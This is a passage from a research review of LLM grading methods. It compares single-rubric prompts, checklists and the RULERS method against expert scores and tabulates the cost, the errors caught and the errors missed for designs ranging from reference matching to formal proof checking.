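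The single rubric did best. Its scores were closer to the experts' than those of baseline graders by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, and in several cases it matched or beat a small group of nonexperts at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Grading a list of items may help with small models or long lists, but it had no consistent advantage.

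The results for RULERS agree in part. Hong, Yao and colleagues compared it with a checklist method and a single overall score. On essays by learners of English, the checklist method did worse than the single score with all four models they tested. RULERS did much better than both, and calibration explains only some of its lead. When the researchers calibrated the single score on the same 200 examples, its kappa on the student essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, still well below the 0.71 for RULERS.

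The RAND study is good evidence against adding structure to a grading prompt for its own sake. It is less informative about a correctness gate, because its graders had no reference answer and it measured closeness to expert scores, not resistance to persuasive wrong answers. A reference answer or a program's output gives the grader new information, while splitting a rubric only divides the information it already has. Dev and colleagues caution that four benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule, and advise developers to check their graders against experts in each field.

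### Costs and remaining errors

The prices below are for different tasks, so they can be compared only roughly. A short factual answer is much cheaper to grade than an olympiad proof.

| Design | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program with a reference | Almost nothing | Wrong final results | Rejects right answers in another form; accepts right results from bad reasoning |
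| Model grader with a reference | About 0.08 cents per short answer | Wrong results in varied wording | Rejects right answers that the references omit |
| References plus retrieved facts | About 0.34 cents per short answer | Many of those false rejections | Errors in the retrieved facts |
| Rubric with checked quotations | One longer grading call, plus a script | Invented evidence and bare claims of compliance | False statements that the answer really contains |
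| Unanimous panel of three | Just under 1 cent per proof | Errors that only one or two graders make | Shared errors; rejects more good proofs |
| Proof split into modules | A call for each module, repeated up to eight times | Steps that don't follow from their premises | Flaws that the rewriting repairs |
| Formal proof checker | Little for the check, far more for the translation | Every invalid step in the formal proof | Mismatches between the formal and written versions |
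| Single rubric prompt | One grading call | Faults that the model can recognize unaided | Persuasive errors that it can't |
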